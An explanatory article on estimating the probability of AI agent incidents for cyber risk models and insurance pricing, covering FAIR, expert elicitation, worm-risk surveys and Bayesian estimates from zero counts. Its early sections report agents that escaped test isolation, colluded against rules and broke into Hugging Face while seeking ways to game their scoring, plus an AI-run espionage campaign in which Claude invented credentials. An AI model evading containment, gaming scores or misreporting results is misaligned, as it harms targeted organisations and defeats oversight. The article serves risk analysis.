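# Estimating the probability of AI agent incidents that have no historical frequency

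## What a risk model needs and what the record lacks

Quantitative risk analysis estimates how much an organisation is likely to lose over a period, usually a year, based on how often a harmful event happens and how much it costs when it does. Motor insurers can estimate the frequency from decades of claims, while analysts of ordinary cybercrime have a shorter and patchier record. There is almost no record of harm done by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long chains of actions on computers with little human input. The first large attack on public record dates from September 2025.

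Companies, insurers and regulators need to estimate the probability of AI agent incidents even without a historical frequency. A bank has to decide how much to spend on defence, and an insurer has to set a premium or turn the customer away. The methods come largely from older fields such as nuclear safety, where engineers had to estimate the probability of accidents that had rarely or never happened. Analysts look for comparable events, question experts under a formal procedure (expert elicitation), check how reliable those experts are, and combine their answers. It helps to specify first exactly which number is missing.

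### Frequency in a cyber risk model

A common framework for cyber risk is FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk. The industry consortium that maintains it sets out its terms in The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*. A threat event occurs when someone or something acts against an asset, whether or not any harm follows. A hacker who attacks a web server and gets nowhere has caused a threat event. A loss event is a threat event that succeeds. The probability that a threat event becomes a loss event goes by the name of vulnerability. Two multiplications then do most of the work:

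loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

expected annual loss = loss event frequency × average loss per event

Both factors in the first line break down further. Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers encounter the asset and how likely they are to act when they do. Vulnerability depends on how the attackers' capability compares with the strength of the defences. Analysts can start at whichever level they have data for. In practice the inputs are ranges, because most losses are small and a few are enormous. Analysts usually simulate thousands of possible years and look at the spread of total losses, but averages are enough to show how the model works.

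In an example with invented figures, 1,000 large financial firms each face two serious intrusion attempts by AI agents a year, and one attempt in 500 causes a loss of more than $10 million. The loss event frequency is 2 × 0.002 = 0.004 per firm per year, or about four events a year across the 1,000 firms. If such a loss averages $25 million, the expected annual loss from these events is $100,000 per firm.

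Loss size is easier to estimate than frequency. The Open Group warns that data on loss size have also been scarce, but a firm can at least work out what a week of downtime or a forensic investigation would cost, and those costs depend only partly on whether a person or an agent broke in. The firm has no comparable basis for estimating frequency, and a frequency estimate that is five times too low makes the expected loss five times too low.

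### Directed and undirected incidents

An AI agent incident is a harmful event in which an AI system carried out most of the steps itself. The incident is directed if a person told the agent to attack a target, and undirected if the agent attacked or did damage that nobody asked for while doing another task.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented directed incident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a group had used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers breached a small number of their targets. Humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Anthropic estimates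 that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though Claude occasionally made up credentials or presented public information as a secret it had extracted.

The undirected case happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack, in environments it had meant to cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed".

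METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The attack seemed to METR to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answer keys. This interpretation deserves some caution because the investigators, who could not read the long transcripts in full, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

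FAIR fits directed incidents better than undirected ones. The Open Group treats malicious programs as extensions of their human creators, and it explains an attacker's decision to act by the value of the target, the effort required and the risk of getting caught. An analyst can assess those factors for the group behind the espionage campaign, but not for the Hugging Face incident, which had no human attacker. The standard also covers accidents, such as a technician tripping over a power cord, and an analyst can model an undirected incident as one. But the number of attempts then depends on how many agents are running, on what tasks and under what safeguards, and much less on how many criminals want a bank's money. Because directed and undirected incidents have different causes, their frequencies need separate estimates before they are added together.

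### Why a few events do not give a rate

A frequency is a count of incidents divided by an exposure, the number of firms, systems or agent-hours observed. For AI agents, both the count and the exposure are hard to measure.

The Hugging Face incident could count as one intrusion, as 700 attacking agents, or as zero if the question is about financial firms losing more than $10 million. The exposure is also unclear. METR reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so one could divide the count by the number of agents, their hours of running time, or the number of companies that run such evaluations. Each choice yields a different rate, and the field has no convention for picking one.

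Sometimes a denominator does exist. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the UK AI Security Institute saw models take unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8 percent. But nobody knows how many test runs are equivalent to a year of ordinary business at a bank, so this rate can't be converted into an annual one.

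The espionage campaign provides some evidence about one FAIR factor, vulnerability, which is the share of threat events that become loss events. The attackers succeeded against a small number of roughly thirty targets. That success rate is only a loose measure of vulnerability, because a state-sponsored group chose the targets for its own reasons and breaking in falls far short of causing a $10 million loss. The campaign provides very little evidence about threat event frequency. Other groups may have run similar operations with other companies' models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude.

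Uneven detection makes the count less reliable. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed in late May 2026 that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of that activity. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, even though it had extensive logs of its agents' actions and, in many cases, their written reasoning. A bank that finds an intruder has only the traces left on its own systems, and it may never learn whether a person or an agent was responsible.

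An incident also has to be reported before it can be counted. Disclosure duties vary from place to place, and public databases mostly collect the harms that are easiest to see. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, examined 713 generative AI incidents in one such database and found that 599 (84 percent) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Unlike deepfakes, intrusions mostly stay out of public view. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies when it looked for them within the industry. A rising total is therefore hard to interpret. Allen cites a count of 362 AI-related incidents of all kinds in 2025, up 55 percent in a year, but some unknown part of that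 rise is due to better reporting.

Even if a regulator secured an agreed measure of exposure and perfect reporting, the attackers would still be changing. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that its evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. No formula converts a doubling in test results into a change in the frequency of losses, but at that pace, one year's count of incidents would reflect attackers with noticeably weaker tools than those of the next year.

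The change may also reach firms that look safe in the old record. In *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026), William Altman of CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, explains that ransomware used to require a team, and the cost of the team limited which victims were worth attacking. If an agent does the team's work, smaller victims become worthwhile. Altman was discussing a real extortion campaign that an agent had run after a human picked the target. He called it "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses", which seems about right for a single campaign.

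Defences also change. OpenAI says it has tightened its isolation and monitoring since July, so a repeat at that company may have become less likely even as its models have become more capable. Statisticians can estimate a rate from very few events, or from none, but the simplest methods assume a known exposure and a constant rate. Waiting for more data only partly solves the problem, because the early events become less relevant as later ones accumulate.

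### Probability as degree of belief

A probability can express a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is in a claim, given what they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not have to be a frequency calculated from past records. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.2 should be willing to pay about $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Two well-informed people can assign different probabilities to the same event without either having made a calculation error.

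On this view, the main check on probability estimates is calibration. People are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that the things they call 20 percent likely happen about one time in five. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. An expert who gave each of the 1,000 invented firms the same 0.4 percent chance of a loss might be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell a weak bank from a strong one.

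Calibration is also a property of many judgements together, so a single outcome cannot establish it. The Open Group calls a risk measurement accurate if the actual result falls within the estimated range, and gives the example of a 10 to 20 percent probability that an earthquake damages a data centre within a year. A year without an earthquake is likely whether the probability is 10 percent or 1 percent, so it does not show whether that range was accurate. An analyst could also pass the Open Group's test every time by giving very wide ranges. A better test is to collect many ranges that an expert holds with 90 percent confidence and check whether about nine in ten contain the true value. The outcomes needed for this test do not yet exist for AI agent incidents, so experts have to be tested on other questions from their field.

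Uncertainty about a rate is different from the random variation that remains even when the rate is known, which more research would not reduce. Suppose an analyst knew that the rate in the invented population was exactly four events a year. The count would still vary from year to year. If losses at different firms arise independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, independent events, and the probability of a year with no events is e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent.

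If the analyst does not know the rate, and thinks one and seven events a year are equally likely rates, the average is still four. But years with very few or very many events become much more probable.

| Belief about the rate (invented figures) | Chance of no events in the year | Chance of nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 a year | 2% | 2% |
| Equally likely to be 1 or 7 a year | 18% | 14% |

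The difference between the two rows matters little to a single firm, whose chance of a loss is about 0.4 percent in both. It matters much more to an insurer that covers all 1,000 firms. Nine losses at $25 million each come to $225 million, against an expected $100 million, and the insurer has to hold capital for years like that. Evidence can reduce the uncertainty about the rate. For example, a single year with eight events would all but rule out the lower rate. So when an expert answers "four", an analyst also needs to know how far above or below four the expert thinks the rate could be.

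The Poisson figures also assume independence, as The Open Group does for FAIR's risk factors. If many firms depend on the same AI model or software, they can suffer losses at the same time, which makes bad years worse even when the average rate stays the same.

### What insurers did in 2026

Insurers have to set a price despite this uncertainty. In the invented example, an insurer that expects one event a year among the 1,000 firms needs $25,000 from each firm to cover its expected losses, while one that expects twenty needs $500,000. Insurers are tempted to refuse the risk because charging too little could ruin them and charging too much drives away customers.

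Many insurers have secured the right to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies available in January 2026. Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that their use was spreading by October. Allen writes that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. In July the ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

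An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it, though. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and Hinton notes that RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO wording. RAND found that the largest group of insurers had taken no position. Their policies neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them, which leaves coverage to be argued over after a claim.

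Cyber policies are the most likely to cover an intrusion at a bank. Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE described AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". AI-driven losses are hard to price because so little claims history exists, according to the same article. An insurer that keeps the cover in place is therefore charging for a frequency that it cannot check against a record. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

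The lack of a frequency estimate is only part of the explanation. Allen also points to a surge in lawsuits, insurers' limited view of how their customers use AI, and the danger that one faulty model causes losses at thousands of policyholders at once. A good frequency estimate would not stop losses from arriving together, so insurers might still cap their cover. Allen's paper is also inconsistent about frequency. Its summary lists loss frequency among the tests of insurability that generative AI fails outright, but its detailed discussion lists average loss size instead.

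It would, however, give them a starting point for setting a premium, and customers are willing to pay one. Allen cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank. More than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent extra for it. Whether 10 percent is more than enough or far too little depends on how often incidents occur.

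## Writing a question that experts can answer and events can settle

Two experts who agree about the risks could still answer "How likely is a rogue AI attack?" with 1 percent and 99 percent because they interpret the question differently. One might picture an agent that escapes its developer and steals a bank's money next year. The other might count any agent that ever enters a system without permission, which already happened in the Hugging Face incident. The average of their answers, 50 percent, would not match either expert's estimate for either event.

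A better question specifies facts that an investigator could later check. For the invented population of financial firms, the question is "Of 1,000 large financial firms, how many will lose over $10 million in 2027 to an intrusion that an AI agent carried out without step-by-step human direction?"

### The terms of the question

Even that wording can be disputed, so the organisers of an expert panel add terms to it. The terms below, like the firms, are invented.

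| What to fix | Terms in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Event | Someone or something gains access to a firm's systems without permission, directly or through a supplier |
| Degree of autonomy | An AI agent carried out most of the steps; people may have picked the target and approved some decisions, or may have played no part |
| Loss threshold | More than $10 million in stolen money, repairs, lost revenue and legal costs by 31 December 2028, before any insurance payment |
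| Exposure | 1,000 named banks, insurers and asset managers, on a list closed on 31 December 2026 |
| Period | The agent first gained access between 1 January and 31 December 2027 |
| Settling source | Three forensic investigators read the firms' confidential loss reports and vote by 31 March 2029 |
| AI capability and release policy | No assumption; experts allow for whatever models and safeguards they expect |

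The autonomy rule determines which known cases would have counted. People still made a few of the decisions in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, so a rule that allowed no human involvement would exclude the best-documented directed incident. A rule that accepted any use of AI would include thefts in which the thief only used a chatbot to draft an email. The word "intrusion" also excludes accidents in which nobody breaks in, such as a bank's own AI assistant wiping a database that it had permission to edit. The bank may lose a fortune this way, and a risk model that covers such accidents needs a second question for them.

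The example counts firms rather than attacks. One agent that reaches 30 firms through a shared supplier adds 30 to the total, while a firm that suffers two large losses adds only one. This count suits an insurer with a policy at each firm, but a police force might prefer to count campaigns.

Whether an agent caused the loss is the hardest thing to settle. The evidence will often be unclear, so the question needs a default rule, such as counting a case only if two of the three investigators think an agent probably caused it. The settled count will then be lower than the true count. If an expert believes that four firms will suffer such a loss and that investigators will recognise half the cases, the expert should forecast a settled count of two, but the loss model should use four. It is safer to ask for both numbers, then use the forecast of the settled count to score the expert and the estimate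 of the true count for pricing.

### Assumptions about AI

The attackers' tools may change between the day the experts answer and the end of the period. An insurer setting a premium for 2027 wants an unconditional answer, which already includes the experts' guesses about new models. An AI company deciding whether to release a model wants conditional answers, one for each choice. An unconditional answer is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert sees a one-in-three chance that a highly capable hacking agent without safeguards becomes free to download by early 2027, and expects eight losses if it does and two if it doesn't. The expert's unconditional answer is then 8 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 4 losses.

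A condition has to be as checkable as the event. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) wanted to know how much damage would follow if AI made it easier to write worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. To make the condition checkable, they asked people to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that 25 percent of individual professional hackers, with access to the best AI models, could write an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. An elite exploit is code that takes control of widely used software remotely, without the victim clicking on anything.

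The condition also specified a release policy. By default, anyone could download the models and use them without safeguards. Separate questions covered two alternatives. In one, companies kept the models on their own servers and trained them to refuse dangerous requests. In the other, selected defenders received unrestricted access four months before everybody else. The median respondent thought either alternative would lower the risk, though respondents disagreed widely about how much. A question that didn't specify the policy would therefore have combined several different forecasts.

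*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) had used the same method for biological attacks, where part of the condition was the result of a randomised trial. A trial measures what people manage to do with AI, which is much closer to harm than a model's score on a set of test problems.

A condition may never come true, however. Halstead and Righetti judged in 2026 that theirs had not, because no version of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusually strong hacking skills, had been publicly released without strong safeguards. Their respondents' conditional forecasts for 2026 will therefore never be scored. Anyone who wants to check a panel's accuracy has to include some unconditional questions too.

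Testing the wording also helps. Halstead and Righetti gave draft questions to a few experts and forecasters, checked how they had understood them, rewrote the questions and repeated the process. For the invented example, an afternoon with three people would probably be enough to find that they disagreed about whether to count a loss at a foreign subsidiary.

### Converting between a rate and a probability

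Some experts think in counts per year and others in the chance that something happens at all. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, one formula connects the two:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

P is the probability of at least one event, and exp(−rate × time) is the Poisson probability of none. At the invented rate of 0.004 losses per firm per year, P varies greatly with how many firms and how much time the question covers.

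| Scope (invented rate of 0.004 per firm per year) | Expected losses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, one year | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| One firm, ten years | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 firms, one month | 0.33 | 28% |
| 100 firms, one year | 0.4 | 33% |
| 1,000 firms, one year | 4 | 98% |

For rare events, the probability and the expected count are almost equal, so people can often confuse them without much error. The two diverge as the count approaches one. In the bottom row, the probability is so close to 100 percent that it carries little information. An expert who expects four losses should answer 98 percent, and one who expects seven should answer 99.9 percent. Few people can feel the difference between those two answers, although the second implies almost twice as many losses. The example therefore asks how many firms will suffer a loss, not whether any will.

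The formula also runs backwards:

rate = −ln(1 − P) / time

An expert who gives a 50 percent chance of at least one loss among the 1,000 firms in 2027 implies a rate of 0.69 losses a year. But this calculation goes wrong if the expert is unsure of the rate. The person from the earlier example, who thinks rates of one and seven losses a year are equally likely, expects four losses but gives only an 82 percent chance of at least one. Putting 82 percent into the formula gives a rate of 1.7, less than half of what the expert expects. So it is better to ask for the expected count, with a range, than to calculate it from a probability.

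Changing the period raises a similar problem. A 10 percent chance in each quarter gives a 34 percent chance over a year if the quarters are independent, since 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. But Halstead and Righetti could not have used this calculation. They first asked what attackers could do within three months, then extended the period to twelve to match the annual risk they wanted to estimate. A hacker who needs eight months to write an exploit would finish within the year but has no chance of finishing in three months, so combining the quarterly chances would wrongly give zero for the year.

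### Asking for the whole or for the parts

An organiser can ask experts for the final number directly, or ask for its components and multiply them, as the cyber risk framework FAIR does. In the invented example, experts could estimate four losses directly, or they could estimate two attempts per firm per year and one success per 500 attempts, from which the organiser would calculate four losses.

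Halstead and Righetti tried both in their worm study. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of high scores in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first wave, in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered only a shortened version. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters again but only four experts. Participants received an average of about $700 each and a 16-page briefing, from which Halstead and Righetti had removed their own estimates to avoid influencing the answers.

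The split version sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists up to the most capable states. For each class it uses two probabilities. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would launch a data-destroying worm within the year if able to. Capability is the chance that a member could build one. Their product, pᵢ, is the chance that class i attacks. The chance that at least one class attacks is then

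P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that a class does not attack, so multiplying the brackets gives the chance that none does. Adding the five probabilities would double-count years in which two classes attack. The last step multiplies P(attack) by the damage from a worm. The authors used their own range for the damage, $1 billion to $150 billion, because they thought it depended more on economics than on knowledge of hacking.

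The study reports median answers for willingness, for writing an elite exploit and for the remaining work of building a worm. Multiplying the three medians gives a rough idea of what each group believed about a world without further AI progress. (The authors themselves ran simulations over the full ranges, so their results differ somewhat.)

| Attackers | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
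| Individual hackers, hobbyist or professional | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal groups | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one attack in a year | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The experts and superforecasters reach fairly similar totals for quite different reasons. The experts' risk comes mostly from the most capable states, and the superforecasters' comes mostly from criminal groups and second-rank states. The authors' total is much lower, clearly because they put the chance that a leading state would be willing at 3 percent, while the median expert put it at 35 percent. That wave had only four experts, so one expert changing an answer could move the median a long way. Still, someone who wants to reduce the disagreement now knows to study states'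 motives rather than their technical skill, which all three groups rate at about 95 percent. Asking for the total directly would have produced only the bottom row and hidden these differences.

### What can go wrong with the parts

Splitting a question helps only if the parts are defined so that their probabilities can be multiplied. In the worm study they don't quite fit together, because willingness refers to at least one attacker in a class, while capability refers to a randomly chosen one. Halstead and Righetti connected the two by assuming that everyone in a class is equally capable. That assumption is harmless for five leading states but strange for professional hackers, of whom the respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000. If AI enabled a quarter of 10,000 hackers to write elite exploits, 2,500 people would have the skill, and it is very likely that at least one willing hacker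 would be among them. The model instead treats this as a one-in-four chance that all 10,000 have the skill and a three-in-four chance that none does. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate estimate for the number of attackers might have been better, and Righetti's earlier model of bioterrorism has one.

The formula for the chance of at least one attack also treats the classes as independent. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two big worms of 2017, are a reason to doubt that independence, since both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency that April. A leak like that raises the danger from several classes in the same year, so attacks cluster in some years and more years have none. The formula then overstates the chance of at least one attack.

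Splitting a question into more parts creates more chances for error. If an expert overestimates the probability of each of ten steps in an attack by 10%, the product will be 2.6 times too high. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that splitting a question makes forecasts more accurate in some cases, but also evidence that simple models do as well as or better than complicated ones when data are scarce. Their compromise of a few parts per class seems sensible, though the trouble with capability shows that a model can also omit a part it needs.

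### How the format changed the answers

For the direct version, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters for the probability of at least one data-destroying worm in 2026 that caused $10 billion or more in damage. Given the assumed AI capability, the median expert answered 41 percent, about 3.5 times the baseline answer for a world without further AI progress. The median superforecaster answered 15 percent, about three times baseline. These ratios imply baselines of around 12 percent for experts and 5 percent for superforecasters.

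Those baselines are far lower than the 38 and 26 percent that come from multiplying the parts, but the two formats asked about different events. The direct question set a threshold of $10 billion, while the split model includes worms that do $1 billion of damage. Half of the experts had also dropped out between the two waves. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the format. Using the same threshold in both versions would have made the comparison much more informative.

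The multipliers also need care, because a loss model uses rates rather than probabilities. A probability of 41 percent corresponds to a rate of 0.53 a year, and the baseline of just under 12 percent corresponds to about 0.125. By the experts' estimates, the assumed capability therefore makes such worms about 4.2 times as frequent, not the 3.5 times obtained by dividing the probabilities.

Format had its clearest effect on the dollar estimates. Halstead and Righetti first calculated expected baseline damage from the direct probabilities, assuming that a major worm would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. This put the expected damage from the year's first major worm at $2.4 billion for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters. They also asked respondents to spread their probability over bins of total annual damage, such as $100 million to $1 billion, and calculated an average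 from the bins, which respondents could correct if it looked wrong. This average was about $15 billion for the median expert and $10 billion for the median superforecaster, again without further AI progress.

The second pair of numbers should be somewhat higher, since it includes every worm in the year, but not six or ten times higher. Small worms can't account for the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 35 percent chance to damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $350 million to the average. The top of the scale matters far more. The same group's median for damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was 0.1 percent, which adds between $1 billion and $10 billion. Had they answered 0.01 percent, it would have added a tenth as much. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, and listing trillion-dollar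 losses on a form encourages people to give them some probability. The paper's damage range had excluded such losses.

Halstead and Righetti call the baseline totals from the bins implausible and put more weight on their other methods, mainly because the totals are about ten times what the historical record implies. That is a fair reason, although the record contains very few large worms. It is harder to explain why the respondents confirmed the totals when they could have changed them. Perhaps they believed them, or perhaps people cannot check a figure of $10 billion against their intuition.

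The question format made much less difference to the estimated effect of AI. Under the assumed capability, the totals from the bins rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the superforecasters, or by factors of about 4.5 and 3.3. These are close to the multipliers from the probability question, which suggests that the forecasters had a steadier view of how much AI would change the risk than of the risk itself. It doesn't show that the multiplier is right, because the same people answered both questions. An organiser could take the baseline from another source and ask the panel mainly for the multiplier. For the invented example, the safest course is to ask only for the number of firms and leave the dollars to the loss model, where an analyst can examine the assumptions about very large losses separately.

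### The dispute over SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, splits the question much further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines written scenarios with numerical estimates. In SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, the parts include the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the resulting damage. A typical question to an expert is how likely a given kind of attacker is to complete a given step against a given target, with help from an AI model that can solve test problems up to a given difficulty.

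When SaferAI presented this work on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter named Fabien guessed that it would be more accurate to describe the AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them to estimate the annual damage. His main argument was that many more people will attempt attacks if they turn out to be very profitable, and banks will spend more on defence if they start to lose a lot of money. Experts can allow for both effects when they estimate the total damage directly, whereas a risk model that multiplies fixed numbers leaves them out.

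In the invented example, suppose AI triples the attempts on each firm from two to six a year and doubles the success rate from one in 500 to one in 250. Expected losses rise from four a year to 24. If the first few losses lead the other firms to improve their security, and the success rate falls back to one in 500, the total is closer to 12. An expert who correctly estimated the success rate against today's defences would still have contributed to a forecast twice as high as it should be.

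Jakub Krys, who replied for SaferAI, agreed that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static. He doubted that a direct question would do better, because the expert would do all the modelling in their head, where nobody can inspect it. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, he wrote, and with a broad one they might imagine quite different scenarios without anyone noticing. In SaferAI's workshops, experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and easier to agree on as a group. A split model also shows where the risk comes from, so a company can see which defence would reduce it most.

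Fabien did not accept that easier agreement is an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organiser has hidden that disagreement by choosing the model for them. This seems right but incomplete. Krys answered that some disagreement about totals arises because people picture different scenarios, and that narrow questions help to remove it. He conceded that averaging over different scenarios might itself be useful, as averaging over many forecasters is, and that SaferAI had not tested this.

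Fabien and Krys disagreed less than their argument suggests. Fabien wanted experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models if necessary, so that the forecasts would be easier to audit. Krys said that SaferAI would like to use both kinds of question and correct the detailed model with the broad answers, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts for it. He relied on a textbook's references to three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that splitting a question into parts improves estimates, and said that the studies were old and might not apply to models like SaferAI's.

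Fabien's case for direct questions looks strongest over periods long enough for attackers and defenders to react, such as a year. Splitting the question loses little over a month, or for a single step such as getting past a login page, because there is less feedback to miss. His case also depends on experts accounting for feedback when they answer a direct question, and the exchange contains no evidence that they do.

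### A comparison that could decide it

An experiment could settle much of this. The organisers would randomly assign experts to two groups and give both the same briefing, time and pay. One group would forecast totals directly. The other would forecast the parts, and the organisers would multiply those forecasts together according to a model they had fixed in advance. Both groups' questions would have to refer to the same event, with the same threshold and period, a condition the worm study did not meet. The organisers would then compare the groups' accuracy using a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known.

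The target question would be a poor test. At a true rate of four losses a year, the count falls between one and eight in 96 percent of years, so a single result could not separate a forecast of three from a forecast of five. The experiment needs dozens of questions about more common events with good records, such as how many hospitals in a country will report a ransomware attack next year, or how many newly discovered software flaws criminals will exploit within a week. Some questions should cover fields where attackers and defenders react quickly to each other, and others should cover fields where they don't, because that is where the two sides of the LessWrong exchange make different predictions. If direct forecasts did better only in the fast-moving fields, that would support Fabien's explanation. If they did worse there as well, it would seem that experts don't account for feedback even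 when the question lets them.

Until someone runs it, organisers can ask for both a direct estimate and one built from parts with little extra work. For the invented firms, each expert would first estimate the number of losses in 2027, because an expert who has already seen the product of the parts will tend to repeat it. The expert would then estimate the attempts per firm and the success rate, separately for attacks that a person directed and for those that nobody asked for. If the direct answer is four and the parts multiply to 20, the organiser shows the expert both numbers and asks which one is wrong. The expert may have assumed that banks would improve their defences, or may never have thought about how many attempts 20 losses would take.

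## Starting from comparable events, near misses and a count of zero

An analyst can make a rough estimate before consulting any experts. Even a record with no events rules out some high rates. Similar past events suggest a range, as do near misses, which are events that stopped partway to a loss. These estimates often differ, and none gives a precise number for AI agent incidents. But if an expert panel later gives a very different answer, it should be able to explain why.

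### What a count of zero proves

Suppose a regulator has watched a country's stock exchanges for two years and no AI agent has shut one down. Zero events divided by two years gives a rate of zero, which is too low to believe. If agents caused a shutdown once every five years on average, there would still be a 67 percent chance of seeing none in two years.

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the rate instead. It takes the Poisson chance of seeing no events in T years, exp(−rate × T), and finds the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

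exp(−rate × T) = 0.05

rate = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For two years without a shutdown, the upper limit is 1.5 shutdowns a year. At any higher rate, the regulator would have had a better than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. This doesn't make 1.5 a likely rate, since every lower rate fits a record of no shutdowns better.

Some analysts want a probability for the next year rather than a limit, and a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provides one. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2). After two years without a shutdown, the chance of one in the next year is 1/4, or 25 percent. The formula assumes that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the first trial. It also requires dividing time into trials, and the choice of unit changes the result even when the evidence is the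 same. If the regulator counts those two years as 24 months without a shutdown, the chance of a shutdown next month is 1/26, and the chance of at least one in the next twelve months is 12/37, or 32 percent.

A method that works directly with rates avoids this problem. The analyst first describes what they believed before looking at the record, which statisticians call a prior. For a rate, the usual choice is a gamma distribution with two settings, a and b. They act like an imaginary record of a events in b years. The real record, n events in T years, simply adds to it:

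average rate = (a + n) / (b + T)

An analyst with no strong views often uses the Jeffreys prior, which sets a to one half and b to zero. It is attractive because it gives the same answer whether the analyst works with events per year or years between events. After two years with no events, the average rate is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 a year. The 95 percent upper bound is about 0.96 a year, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet with GAMMA.INV(0.95, 0.5, 0.5).

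| Belief before the two quiet years | Average rate afterwards | 95% upper bound | Chance of an event next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.50 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 0.25 | 0.96 | 18% |
| Events are rare (a = 0.5, b = 5) | 0.07 | 0.27 | 6% |

The first row has the same bound as the rule of three. Anyone who reads the rule as "I am 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1.5" has therefore assumed that, before the record began, a thousand shutdowns a year were as plausible as one. The bound in every row depends heavily on the prior, and a longer period without events won't change that. After 20 years without an event, the first two bounds are 0.15 and 0.096, still a factor of 1.6 apart. They converge only once events occur, and after ten events they are within 4 percent of each other.

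All of these bounds assume that the regulator would have noticed a shutdown and known its cause. If it would recognise only half of such events, two years of observation count as only one, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 a year instead of 1.5.

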